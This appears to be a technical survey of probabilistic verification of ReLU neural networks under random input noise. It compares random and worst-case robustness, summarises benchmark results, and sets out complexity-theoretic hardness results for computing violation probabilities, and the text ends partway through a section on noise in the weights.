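# Verifying neural networks under random input noise: computational hardness, methods and convex relaxations

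## Random noise, worst-case perturbations and what a verifier proves

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another, such as a score for each possible label. Engineers fit its parameters to data, and the network usually works well on inputs that resemble the data. However, its answer can still change when an input shifts slightly. Neural network verification aims to prove mathematically that the output stays acceptable under such shifts. In the probabilistic form of the problem, the input carries random noise with a known distribution, and the goal is to prove that the output stays acceptable with high probability, say 99.99%.

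### Networks, specifications and the violation probability

Most of the methods concern ReLU networks. A ReLU network alternates affine maps (multiply by a matrix, add a vector) with a step that replaces every coordinate $t$ by $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, write it as a composition

$$f = g^{(N)} \circ \sigma^{(N-1)} \circ \cdots \circ \sigma^{(1)} \circ g^{(1)},$$

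where each $g$ is affine and each $\sigma$ is a layer of ReLUs. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so the whole network is affine in pieces: fix which ReLUs are on and which are off (the activation pattern), and $f$ is an ordinary affine function on the set of inputs that share the pattern.

A specification is the condition that the output must meet. For a classifier that gives the clean input $x_0$ the label $c$, the usual specification is that $c$ keeps the highest score. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) expresses this through the margin $f_c(x) - f_t(x)$, which is positive when $c$ scores higher than another label $t$. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows any finite list of affine inequalities on the output, which also covers a controller whose command must stay within limits.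 The last affine layer can absorb a single inequality, which leaves a network $m$ with one output and the specification $m(x) \ge 0$. A classifier with $K$ labels has $K-1$ margins, and the probability that at least one of them is negative is at most the sum of the probabilities that each is negative.

Now let the input be random: $X = x_0 + w$, where the noise $w$ follows a known distribution, most often a Gaussian. The violation probability is

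$$\mathbb{P}\big(m(X) < 0\big),$$

and the decision problem is whether $\mathbb{P}(m(X) \ge 0)$ reaches a required level $\eta$. (Wang and Tsiotras ask for $m(X) > 0$. The difference matters only when the margin equals zero with positive probability, which a ReLU network permits, since it can be constant on a whole region.)

### Two questions about the same network

Worst-case verification checks whether the specification holds for every input in a chosen set, typically all inputs within some distance of $x_0$. It does not use a noise distribution. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, lists several versions of the problem: whether the set contains a violating input, how large the set can grow before one appears, and which input in it has the worst effect. Verification under random noise instead measures what share of the noise leads to a violation.

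Under Gaussian noise in every direction, the violation probability is zero exactly when no violation exists anywhere in the input space. A ReLU network is continuous, so if one input violates the specification, a small neighbourhood of it does too, and the noise gives every such neighbourhood some positive probability. Once the violation probability is above zero, the answers to the random-noise and worst-case questions quickly diverge because of the geometry of noise in many dimensions.

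Suppose $w$ has $n$ independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its expected squared length is $n\sigma^2$, and its length concentrates near $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, with a standard deviation of about $0.7\sigma$ however large $n$ is. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3072$ coordinates. Noise on such an image has a length of about $55\sigma$, although its largest coordinate almost never exceeds $5\sigma$. The component of the noise along any fixed direction is still Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$.

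Suppose a classifier has the linear margin $m(x_0 + w) = r + u \cdot w$, where $u$ has length one. The nearest violating inputs then lie just beyond distance $r$ from $x_0$. If $r = 6\sigma$, the violation probability is $\Phi(-6)$, about one in a billion, regardless of the number of dimensions. Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A ball around $x_0$ must have a radius of about $55\sigma$ to contain half of the noise vectors. The classifier fails worst-case verification over this ball because a step of slightly more than $6\sigma$ against $u$ already violates the specification. It also fails over much smaller sets. If the entries of $u$ all have the same size, shifting every coordinate by $0.11\sigma$ in its harmful direction is enough. Random noise is about nine times as large in each coordinate, but it violates the specification only about once in a billion draws because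 the coordinates' contributions mostly cancel.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this. They compare the distance $r$ from $x_0$ to the decision boundary with the distance to a label change in a random direction. In $d$ dimensions the second is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the first. For two classes separated by a flat boundary with unit normal $u$, this is because the distance along a random unit vector $v$ is $r/|u \cdot v|$, and $|u \cdot v|$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The theorem's bounds on the ratio are loose for a single direction, roughly $0.3\sqrt{d}$ and $33\sqrt{d}$ with its error parameter at 0.05, since a random direction can be almost parallel to the boundary. For curved boundaries the theorem requires a curvature that shrinks in proportion to $1/d$, which is a severe condition, so the evidence for deep networks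 comes more from their experiments, where the estimates closely matched the measured robustness. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, obtained the same $\sqrt{d}$ scaling for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, and also found good agreement on deep image classifiers.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied an opponent who chooses the worst perturbation within a random subspace of dimension $m$. The factor then falls to $\sqrt{d/m}$. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, the factor is 10 whatever the size of the input, so even a little adversarial freedom removes most of the protection that high dimension gives.

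### When each question is the right one

Much real noise is not chosen by an adversary. Weng and colleagues give the examples of data quantisation (rounding values to a limited number of levels), input preprocessing and background noise in the environment; measurement error is another. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that the worst-case requirement is too strong outside malicious settings, because nearby inputs are not equally likely and a failure on a very improbable one may be acceptable. Their definition of probabilistic robustness concerns pairs of nearby inputs drawn from the whole data distribution, whereas the violation probability used here concerns one input and its noise. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, make the related point that a few rare events account for a disproportionate part of the ordinary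 performance given up by worst-case training.

There is also a practical reason. Safety engineers work with failure rates, such as the probability that a plant's emergency shutdown system fails when needed, and they set a tolerable level above zero. They can use a violation probability in their calculations, but not the mere fact that a bad input exists. Zhao cautions that no rigorous method yet derives a claim about the whole system, which includes backups and human operators, from a figure for one network.

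Random noise can still cause networks to misclassify inputs. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, cite earlier findings that networks trained on CIFAR and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had high misclassification rates under random noise. Weng and colleagues cite an example of Gaussian noise fooling Google's commercial image-recognition service.

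But an attacker chooses the perturbation rather than sampling it from a distribution. In the linear example the harmful direction is the negative gradient of the margin, so anyone who can compute that gradient finds the one-in-a-billion failure at the first attempt. A tiny violation probability therefore gives almost no assurance for a network that faces attackers. The worst-case question also needs no model of the noise, which is an advantage even when nobody is attacking. A violation probability is only as reliable as the noise distribution it assumes, and a different choice of distribution can change it greatly.

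### What PRBench measured

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared robustness to random and adversarial perturbations across 229 trained networks, covering ten architectures and seven image datasets. For random perturbations, they drew 100 within a fixed radius of each test image that a network classified correctly and recorded how many left the label correct. For adversarial perturbations, they measured accuracy under several attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard combination of attack algorithms. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-Base, a larger transformer. "Noise training" adds uniform noise to the training images. "Adversarial training" uses perturbations that a gradient-based attack finds during training. The radius limits the change in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

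| Network and training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Label kept, uniform noise, radius 0.03 | Label kept, uniform noise, radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| ResNet-18, noise training | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |
| ViT-Base, standard | 98.30% | 0% | 98.92% | 81.72% |
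| ViT-Base, noise training | 98.04% | 0% | 99.51% | 87.96% |
| ViT-Base, adversarial training | 87.38% | 42.62% | 99.70% | 96.80% |

The standard ResNet-18 keeps its label under almost 98% of small random perturbations, but an attack changes its label on every image. Noise training improves robustness to random perturbations, but the attack still succeeds on every image. Adversarial training improves robustness to both, and its lead under random noise widens as the radius grows, but it lowers clean accuracy by eleven percentage points. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that practitioners may have little need for separate training methods aimed at random noise.

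The columns have different denominators because accuracy under attack counts all test images, while the noise figures count only those that the network classifies correctly without noise. Of the images that the adversarially trained ResNet-18 classifies correctly, about 55% survive AutoAttack. The averages also obscure differences between images. For the standard ResNet-18, one in ten correctly classified images loses its label on more than 1% of the small perturbations. The results also depend on the noise model, since at radius 0.10 the same network keeps its label on 61.65% of uniform perturbations but on only 44.20% of Gaussian ones.

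These measurements prove little about rare events. If the violation probability is one in a thousand, 100 random draws will contain no violations about nine times out of ten. Similarly, a failed attack does not show that no violating input exists.

### Exact values, sound bounds and confidence guarantees

Ideally, a verifier would compute the exact violation probability. Li and colleagues call this calculation intractable. A partial explanation is that the number of activation patterns can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

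Li and colleagues compute a sound bound, an interval $[L, U]$ that must contain the exact probability of meeting the specification. They cut the input space into boxes and try to prove each box entirely safe or entirely unsafe. $L$ is the total probability of the boxes proved safe, and $U$ is one minus the total probability of those proved unsafe. If the interval is $[0.9990, 0.9996]$, the network meets a requirement of 99.9% and fails one of 99.99%, but deciding a requirement of 99.93% takes a narrower interval.

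A confidence guarantee comes from random samples and involves two probabilities. A typical guarantee is that the violation probability is below $10^{-3}$, with $\delta = 10^{-6}$. Here $10^{-3}$ bounds the probability that the noise the network meets in use causes a violation, while $\delta$ bounds the probability that the verifier's random samples led it to state a false bound. Accepting this small risk allows the method to treat the network as a black box. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) takes this approach for arbitrary networks and input distributions.

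The vocabulary in the literature can be misleading. Weng and colleagues use the phrase "confidence level of 99.99%" for a sound lower bound on the probability, over the noise, that the predicted label stays the same, and they compute this bound without sampling. Conversely, *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method that resembles a conventional worst-case proof but estimates each neuron's range from random samples, so its conclusions hold only at a stated confidence level.

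Wang and Tsiotras call a verifier sound if the specification holds with probability at least $\eta$ whenever the verifier certifies that it does, and complete if it certifies this whenever it is true. Either property is easy to obtain alone, since a program that never certifies anything is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. Sampling methods are not sound by this definition because of $\delta$. Relaxations, which replace the network with a looser and simpler description, are sound but usually incomplete. When they fail to certify a network, it may violate the specification, or the description may just be too loose. *BaB-prob* is sound and complete for ReLU networks because it keeps splitting the problem until the looseness no longer prevents a decision, which can take very long. In practice, soundness also requires that rounding errors don't affect the result.

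### The running example

One small network makes it possible to compare the methods in numbers:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \cdots + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_n), \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_n), \qquad \text{specification } f(x) \le c.$$

The $n$ inputs are independent, each Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first affine map leaves the input unchanged, the second sums the ReLU outputs, and the margin is $c - f(x)$. The quantity of interest is $\mathbb{P}(f(x) > c)$.

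The function $f$ is nonnegative and has no upper limit, so for every $c \ge 0$ some input violates the specification, and the worst-case question makes sense only over a bounded set. Each input coordinate is positive with probability one half, independently of the others, so all $2^n$ activation patterns are equally likely and a verifier cannot save work by ignoring rare ones. But because $f$ is a sum of $n$ independent terms with the same distribution, ordinary probability theory gives the true answer to high accuracy, and each method's error can be measured against it.

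## Why the exact probability is hard to compute

### The sum over activation patterns

Fix an activation pattern $s$. The margin is then an affine function $m_s$, and so is the input of every ReLU, which means that the inputs producing this pattern satisfy one linear inequality per ReLU. They form a polyhedron $R_s$, a region with flat faces. The violating inputs inside $R_s$ satisfy one more linear inequality, $m_s(x) < 0$, and form a smaller polyhedron. Adding up the pieces gives the violation probability:

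$$\mathbb{P}\big(m(X) < 0\big) = \sum_{s} \mathbb{P}\big(X \in R_s,\; m_s(X) < 0\big).$$

In the running example with $n = 2$ and $c = 3$, the patterns are the four quadrants of the plane. $Q = 1 - \Phi$ denotes the upper tail of the standard normal distribution.

- If both inputs are negative, the output is zero and the quadrant contributes nothing.
- If only $x_1$ is positive, a violation needs $x_1 > c$, which contributes $Q(c)/2$. The quadrant where only $x_2$ is positive contributes the same amount.
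- If both are positive, a violation needs $x_1 + x_2 > c$. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees, to $u = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which are again independent standard Gaussians. The region becomes $u > c/\sqrt{2}$ with $|v| < u$, so its probability is

$$\int_{c/\sqrt2}^{\infty} \varphi(u)\,\big(2\Phi(u) - 1\big)\,du = \Phi(c/\sqrt2)\,Q(c/\sqrt2),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The total is

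$$\mathbb{P}(f(x) > c) = Q(c) + \Phi(c/\sqrt{2})\,Q(c/\sqrt{2}),$$

which for $c = 3$ is $0.0013 + 0.0167$, or about 0.018. More than nine tenths of it comes from the quadrant in which both inputs are moderately large.

With $n$ inputs the sum has $2^n$ terms, more than $10^{15}$ of them for $n = 50$. In this example symmetry makes most of the work unnecessary. All patterns with $k$ active ReLUs contribute equally, so

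$$\mathbb{P}(f(x) > c) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k} 2^{-n}\, \mathbb{P}\big(|Z_1| + \cdots + |Z_k| > c\big),$$

with independent standard Gaussians $Z_i$. That leaves $n + 1$ terms, and a computer can find each one to high accuracy by convolving one-dimensional densities. Convolution would work even if the ReLUs had different weights in the sum. It relies on each ReLU reading its own independent input, and in an ordinary network the neurons share their inputs.

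For a general network, the sum can therefore have exponentially many terms, and each term is the probability of a high-dimensional polyhedron, which may itself be hard to compute. Complexity theory has results on both difficulties. In these results, computing the probability exactly means computing it to any requested number of digits, in time polynomial in the size of the network and the number of digits.

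### Deciding whether a violation exists

Before measuring the violating set, one can ask whether it contains any inputs. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that this question is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

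For a ReLU network, the certificate is an activation pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, all the conditions are linear inequalities, and linear programming can check in polynomial time whether some input satisfies them. An earlier proof by Guy Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as the certificate. Sälzer and Lange point out that this proof did not show that some violating input has a short description. Their own proof does, and it also shows that the problem is solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded, because a program can try every pattern.

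The hardness half starts from 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or", such as "$X_1$ or not $X_2$ or $X_3$". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, take a network with inputs in $[0,1]^n$, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and with the output

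$$y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|x_i - \tfrac12\right| \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \ell_{j1} - \ell_{j2} - \ell_{j3}\big).$$

Here $\ell$ stands for $x_i$ if the literal is $X_i$ and for $1 - x_i$ if it is "not $X_i$". Two ReLUs make an absolute value, because $|t| = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$, so one hidden layer is enough. Each absolute value is at most $\tfrac12$ and reaches $\tfrac12$ only when $x_i$ is exactly 0 or 1. At such an input, each clause term is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. So $y(x)$ never exceeds $n/2$, and it equals $n/2$ exactly when $x$ is a satisfying assignment. A program that could tell whether the network reaches $n/2$ would solve 3-SAT. (The terms that force the inputs to 0 or 1 matter. In the original proof by Katz and colleagues, the corresponding part of the network accepted every number between 0 and 1.)

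This argument needs a small change for random noise. The inputs with $y(x) = n/2$ are isolated corners of the cube, and continuous noise hits them with probability zero. We therefore define a violation as $y(x) > n/2 - \tfrac14$. If the formula is satisfiable, the violating set contains a small box at each satisfying corner, so it has positive volume. A box of side $1/(4(n+m))$ fits because moving every coordinate inwards by at most $t$ lowers $y(x)$ by at most $t$ per variable and $t$ per clause.

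The set must also be empty when the formula is unsatisfiable. Suppose an input violates the new specification, and we round each coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1. The coordinates move by less than $\tfrac14$ in total. If the rounded assignment made a clause false, the values of its three literals before rounding would sum to less than $\tfrac34$, even if one variable occurred three times. The clause term would then exceed $\tfrac14$, and the input would not violate the specification. Every violating input therefore rounds to a satisfying assignment.

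Gaussian noise can leave the cube, but subtracting $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 1)$ for each variable is enough to extend the argument to the whole space, because the output then also falls as $x_i$ moves below 0 or above 1. So even deciding whether a violation probability is zero or positive is NP-hard.

The weights in these networks are simple numbers such as $-1$, $\tfrac12$ and 1. Sälzer and Lange show that the worst-case problem stays NP-hard even if every weight and bias comes from a set of three values $\{-c, 0, d\}$, for any positive rational $c$ and $d$.

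### Counting violations

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studies networks whose inputs come from a finite grid and proves that counting the grid points that violate the specification is #P-complete. Dividing this count by the total number of grid points gives the violation probability under uniform noise on the grid. #P is the class of problems that count solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and #P-complete problems are the hardest in that class. If we know how many solutions there are, we also know whether any exist, so #P-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and researchers believe that they are much harder.

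The proof again turns a 3-SAT formula into a network, but now each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input. Counting the violations therefore counts the satisfying assignments, which is a standard #P-complete problem. The one-to-one match depends on allowing only 0 and 1 as inputs, as Marzari and colleagues do in the proof. Their network lacks the terms that hold the inputs at 0 and 1, so the match can fail on a finer grid, although they suggest that one would also work. For example, if every coordinate is $\tfrac12$, the three literals of any clause add up to $\tfrac32$, so the network evaluates every clause as true whatever the formula.

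A steep ramp carries the result over to continuous noise. Let the inputs be independent standard Gaussians, as in the running example, and let the first layer compute

$$s_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(K x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(K x_i - 1)$$

for a large constant $K$. This is 0 when $x_i \le 0$, 1 when $x_i \ge 1/K$, and something in between only with probability below $0.4/K$. The $s_i$ are thus almost perfect fair coin flips. Let the second layer add up the clause terms from before, with $s_i$ in place of $x_i$, and let a violation be a total below $\tfrac12$. If $N$ of the $2^n$ assignments satisfy the formula, the violation probability differs from $N/2^n$ by at most $0.4\,n/K$. With $K = n\,2^{n+1}$ the difference is at most a fifth of $1/2^n$, so multiplying the probability by $2^n$ and rounding gives $N$. Writing down $K$ takes only slightly more than $n$ binary digits. Computing the violation probability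 under Gaussian noise is therefore #P-hard for networks with two hidden layers.

The decision problem from the previous section, whether the specification holds with probability at least $\eta$, is no easier in general. A program could find $N$ by binary search over $\eta$, solving the decision problem about $n + 1$ times.

Marzari and colleagues also built an exact counter. It repeatedly splits the input box in half until an ordinary worst-case verifier can show that each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. On three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, it took 196 to 234 minutes on a desktop computer. On networks of the same size but with five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

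### One polytope is already hard

The networks above hide their violations among exponentially many activation patterns. But a single pattern can be hard on its own. Consider

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 \cdot x - b_1) + \cdots + \mathrm{ReLU}(a_m \cdot x - b_m)$$

with the specification $g(x) \le 0$. The output is zero exactly when every $a_i \cdot x \le b_i$, so the inputs that meet the specification form one polyhedron. Assume that it is bounded, which makes it a polytope. Its interior has a single activation pattern, with every ReLU off.

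Computing the probability can be hard even when the yes-or-no questions are easy, as they are here. Some input always violates the specification because the polytope is bounded, and one linear program determines whether any input meets it. Under uniform noise on a cube that contains the polytope, the probability of meeting the specification is the polytope's volume divided by the cube's. Computing the polytope's volume is #P-hard, whether the polytope is described by its faces or by its corners, a classical result cited in *Efficient computation of the volume of a polytope in high-dimensions* (Chevallier, Cazals and Fearnhead, 2022).

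A cube cut by one plane is enough for this, a result that goes back to Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze. In verification terms, the exact violation probability of a linear classifier is #P-hard to compute under uniform noise on a cube. The proof is short enough to give in outline. Let $a$ have positive integer entries. Inclusion and exclusion over the corners of the cube gives the volume below the plane:

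$$V(b) = \mathrm{vol}\{x \in [0,1]^n : a \cdot x \le b\} = \frac{1}{n!\,a_1 \cdots a_n} \sum_{v \in \{0,1\}^n} (-1)^{|v|} \max(0,\, b - a \cdot v)^n,$$

where $|v|$ is the number of ones in $v$. Between one integer $b$ and the next, $V$ is a polynomial of degree at most $n$. Its leading coefficient, apart from the known factor in front, is

$$E(b) = \sum_{v:\; a \cdot v \le b} (-1)^{|v|},$$

the number of corners below the plane with an even number of ones minus the number with an odd number. Computing $V$ at $n + 1$ points in the interval determines the polynomial and with it $E(b)$.

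We can turn this signed count into an ordinary one by adding a constant $M$ larger than $a_1 + \cdots + a_n$ to every weight. A corner $v$ with $k$ ones then has weighted sum $a \cdot v + kM$, so corners with different numbers of ones fall into separate ranges. If $E_M$ is the signed count for the new weights and $b$ is below $M$, then $E_M(kM + b) - E_M(kM - 1)$ is $(-1)^k$ times the number of corners with exactly $k$ ones and $a \cdot v \le b$. Removing the signs and adding over all $k$ gives the total number of corners with $a \cdot v \le b$. This is the number of subsets of items with weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that fit in a knapsack of capacity $b$, another standard #P-complete quantity. About $2(n+1)^2$ volume computations are enough to find it.

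This hardness comes from weights with many digits. If the weights are small integers, a program can compute $V(b)$ in polynomial time. It goes through the inputs one at a time and keeps a table of how many corners, counted with their signs, give each possible value of $a \cdot v$. The table has $a_1 + \cdots + a_n + 1$ entries, and the formula for $V(b)$ needs one term per entry. But a weight with only $n$ binary digits can be nearly $2^n$, which makes the table exponentially long. Complexity theorists call such an algorithm pseudo-polynomial.

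Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, find the same dependence for additive models, which add up separate functions of the individual inputs. When some inputs are fixed and the others can each take a few permitted values, counting the combinations that leave the predicted class unchanged is #P-complete. The problem becomes tractable when the weights are written in unary, so that a weight of 1000 takes a thousand symbols. They take this as a sign that lower precision could make the calculation practical. This remedy works for additive models but not for general ReLU networks, which are hard to verify even with the coarse weights of the 3-SAT construction.

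Under Gaussian noise, the linear classifier's violation probability is easy to compute because it is a single value of $\Phi$. A polytope with many faces has no such formula. If the noise is very wide compared with the polytope, the Gaussian density is almost constant over the polytope, and the probability is approximately the volume times a known factor. A method that computed Gaussian probabilities of polytopes to enough digits would therefore also give their volumes. The volume algorithms that Chevallier and colleagues improve use the same relation.

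### Approximating within a factor

Since exact values are generally too hard to compute, one might accept an approximation. For rare failures, the natural requirement is a small relative error, such as being within a factor of two of the true probability. The difference between failure rates of $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ and $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ matters little, but $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-4}$ can call for different decisions.

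Estimating the probability within a given factor is also NP-hard for general ReLU networks, however large the factor. Such an estimate must be zero exactly when the true probability is zero, so an algorithm with a guaranteed relative error would distinguish zero from positive probabilities. On the 3-SAT networks with the lowered threshold, this would solve 3-SAT. Allowing randomness does not help much. A polynomial-time method that achieved the relative error in at least two thirds of its runs would solve every problem in NP in randomised polynomial time, which most researchers consider almost as unlikely as solving them in polynomial time without randomness.

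The probabilities in this argument are far smaller than any that engineers set as requirements. The box at a satisfying corner has volume $(4(n+m))^{-n}$, which is about $10^{-52}$ for 20 variables and 80 clauses. If the true probability is known to exceed one in a million, random sampling gives a good relative estimate with some multiple of a million runs of the network. Estimating it to within a given additive error takes fewer runs, because the number of samples needed does not depend on the network. For one collision-avoidance network, the randomised counting method of Marzari and colleagues took about four hours to return an interval from 2.35% to 5.22%, at 99% confidence. Roughly 13,000 plain random samples would give an interval of that width.

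The volume of a single convex body can be estimated to within a chosen relative error, even though computing it exactly is #P-hard. The algorithms that Chevallier and colleagues review run in polynomial time and return an estimate within a factor $1 + \varepsilon$ of the volume with probability at least $1 - \delta$. They begin with a Gaussian so narrow that almost all of it lies inside the polytope, and widen it in stages until it is nearly flat across the polytope. At each stage they sample the current Gaussian with a random walk inside the polytope, and use the samples to estimate the ratio between the integrals of the current and next Gaussians over the polytope. The product of the ratios gives the volume. The number of queries needed to check whether points lie in the body has fallen from about $d^{23}$ in $d$ dimensions for the first such algorithm to about $d^3$, apart from logarithmic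 factors. Chevallier and colleagues report run times of a few minutes on a single processor core for dimensions up to 500. They add that the fast implementations, including their own, relax the theoretical guarantees because the provable versions involve very large constants.

Convexity matters because a random walk can reach every part of a convex body without passing through a bottleneck. The violating set of a 3-SAT network consists of tiny regions around scattered corners of the cube that a walk cannot reach from elsewhere. Given a short list of the polytopes that make up the violating set, a program could estimate the probability of each and add the results. But in the hard cases, it cannot find out which of the exponentially many polytopes are nonempty.

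In the running example, $f$ is a sum of convex functions, so the inputs with $f(x) \le c$ form a convex set. Random walks can therefore estimate the probability of meeting the specification, which is 0.982, with a small relative error. The violation probability is one minus this, or 0.018. A 1% relative error in 0.982 is an absolute error of about 0.01, which is more than half the violation probability.

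### What the input dimension contributes

The 3-SAT construction uses one input per logical variable, so it leaves open whether verification is easy for networks with few inputs. A single hidden layer of $h$ ReLUs divides $d$-dimensional input space into at most $\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{h}{i}$ regions with flat boundaries. If $d$ is fixed, this number grows like $h^d$, so a program can list all the regions and compute the volume of each violating piece in polynomial time. With $L$ hidden layers of $h$ ReLUs each, the number of regions grows at most like $h^{Ld}$.

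The table gives the maximum number of regions for one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, and the number of points in a grid with spacing 0.01 on the unit cube. The last row uses the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image.

| Inputs | Grid points | Maximum number of regions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,201 | 5,051 |
| 5 | about $10^{10}$ | about $7.9 \times 10^{7}$ |
| 10 | about $10^{20}$ | about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ |
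| 3072 | about $10^{6157}$ | $2^{100}$, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |

The number of regions stops growing when $d$ reaches the number of ReLUs, because 100 ReLUs have only $2^{100}$ activation patterns. The number of grid points keeps growing with $d$, and the grid misses any violation that fits between its points.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that verification is almost certainly not fixed-parameter tractable with respect to the input dimension $d$. A fixed-parameter tractable problem has an algorithm in which $d$ affects only the factor multiplying a fixed power of the network's size, as in a running time of $2^d$ times that power. The paper proves that deciding whether a network with a single hidden layer has a positive output for some input is W[1]-hard with respect to $d$. Most researchers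 believe that the hardest problems in the class W[1] are not fixed-parameter tractable.

The proof starts from the multicoloured clique problem. Given a graph whose vertices have $k$ colours, the task is to find $k$ vertices, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. Trying all combinations takes a time that grows like the number of vertices to the power $k$, and nobody knows a method that avoids having $k$ in the exponent. Froese and colleagues build a network whose input dimension is only proportional to $k$ and whose output is positive somewhere exactly when such a clique exists. This also yields a lower bound on the running time. Under the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes a time exponential in $n$, every algorithm for the problem needs a time of at least

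$$h^{\Omega(d)},$$

meaning that the exponent must grow in proportion to $d$. The simple method of listing all regions is therefore close to optimal for networks of fixed depth.

The lower bound also applies to approximating the violation probability with a guaranteed relative error. Under Gaussian noise, a single violating input makes this probability positive, so an algorithm with that guarantee could decide whether a violating input exists. This is the question Froese and colleagues studied, so the algorithm would need at least as much time as their bound requires. The bound does not apply to additive error, because sampling reaches a given additive error with about the same number of samples in every dimension.

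It would still be a mistake to regard dimension as the whole cause. Froese and colleagues also prove that verification is NP-hard for networks with a single input if the number of layers can grow. Folding explains how one number can carry so much information. The function

$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$$

maps $[0, \tfrac12]$ onto $[0,1]$ and then maps $[\tfrac12, 1]$ back over the same range. Applying it $n$ times takes only $2n$ ReLUs and creates $2^n$ linear pieces on the unit interval. If $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, the answers to the questions whether $x$, $T(x)$, $T(T(x))$ and so on exceed $\tfrac12$ are independent fair coin flips. A deep network can read off $n$ of them with steep ramps, treat them as the variables of a formula and evaluate the clauses. By the rounding argument used above for Gaussian inputs, its violation probability reveals the number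 of satisfying assignments. So the exact probability is #P-hard even for one uniformly distributed input.

*The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (Myrisiotis, 2026) uses folding in a related result about averages. For a network with one uniform input, deciding whether the mean squared output reaches a given threshold is as hard as comparing a sum of exponentially many fractions with that threshold. The exact mean can be too long to write down, because for some networks with a description of length about $n \log n$, its denominator has on the order of $2^n$ binary digits. This result concerns the average size of the output, not the probability of a violation, but it illustrates how much detail a short description of a deep network can contain.

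The problem is therefore tractable for networks with few inputs and few layers, but it becomes hard in general when either number grows. The exact counter of Marzari and colleagues ran out of time on five-input networks whose regions could in principle be enumerated. But with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, the bound $h^{Ld}$ on the number of regions is $32^{10}$, or about $10^{15}$.

### Random noise on the weights

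Hard examples sometimes depend on numerical coincidences that would not occur in practice. The best-known case is the simplex method for linear programming, which takes exponential time on specially constructed problems but polynomial expected time if small random noise is added to the numbers in any problem. Smoothed analysis studies this expected time, averaged over the noise, for the worst starting problem. The networks built from 3-SAT also look artificial, so noise on their weights might make them easy to verify.

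In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) argues that exact verification remains hard when random noise disturbs the network's own weights and biases rather than its input. The verifier must answer the worst-case question over a cube of inputs. Every parameter starts between $-1$ and 1, receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005), and is then rounded. Soltanalian's theorem is that no verifier can answer correctly on every such network in expected time that is always polynomial, unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time randomised algorithm. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each ReLU has at most three inputs.

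The difficulty in such a proof is that a small gap between safe and unsafe networks disappears once many weights have moved. Soltanalian therefore starts from a stronger form of 3-SAT hardness, due to Johan Håstad. It is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. A network with four ReLUs per clause turns a formula with $m$ clauses into an output whose maximum over the cube is exactly

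$$\frac{m - u}{3},$$

where $u$ is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false. The two kinds of formula then give maxima that differ by at least $m/30$. With the threshold halfway between them, each side has a margin of $m/60$, or about $0.017m$.

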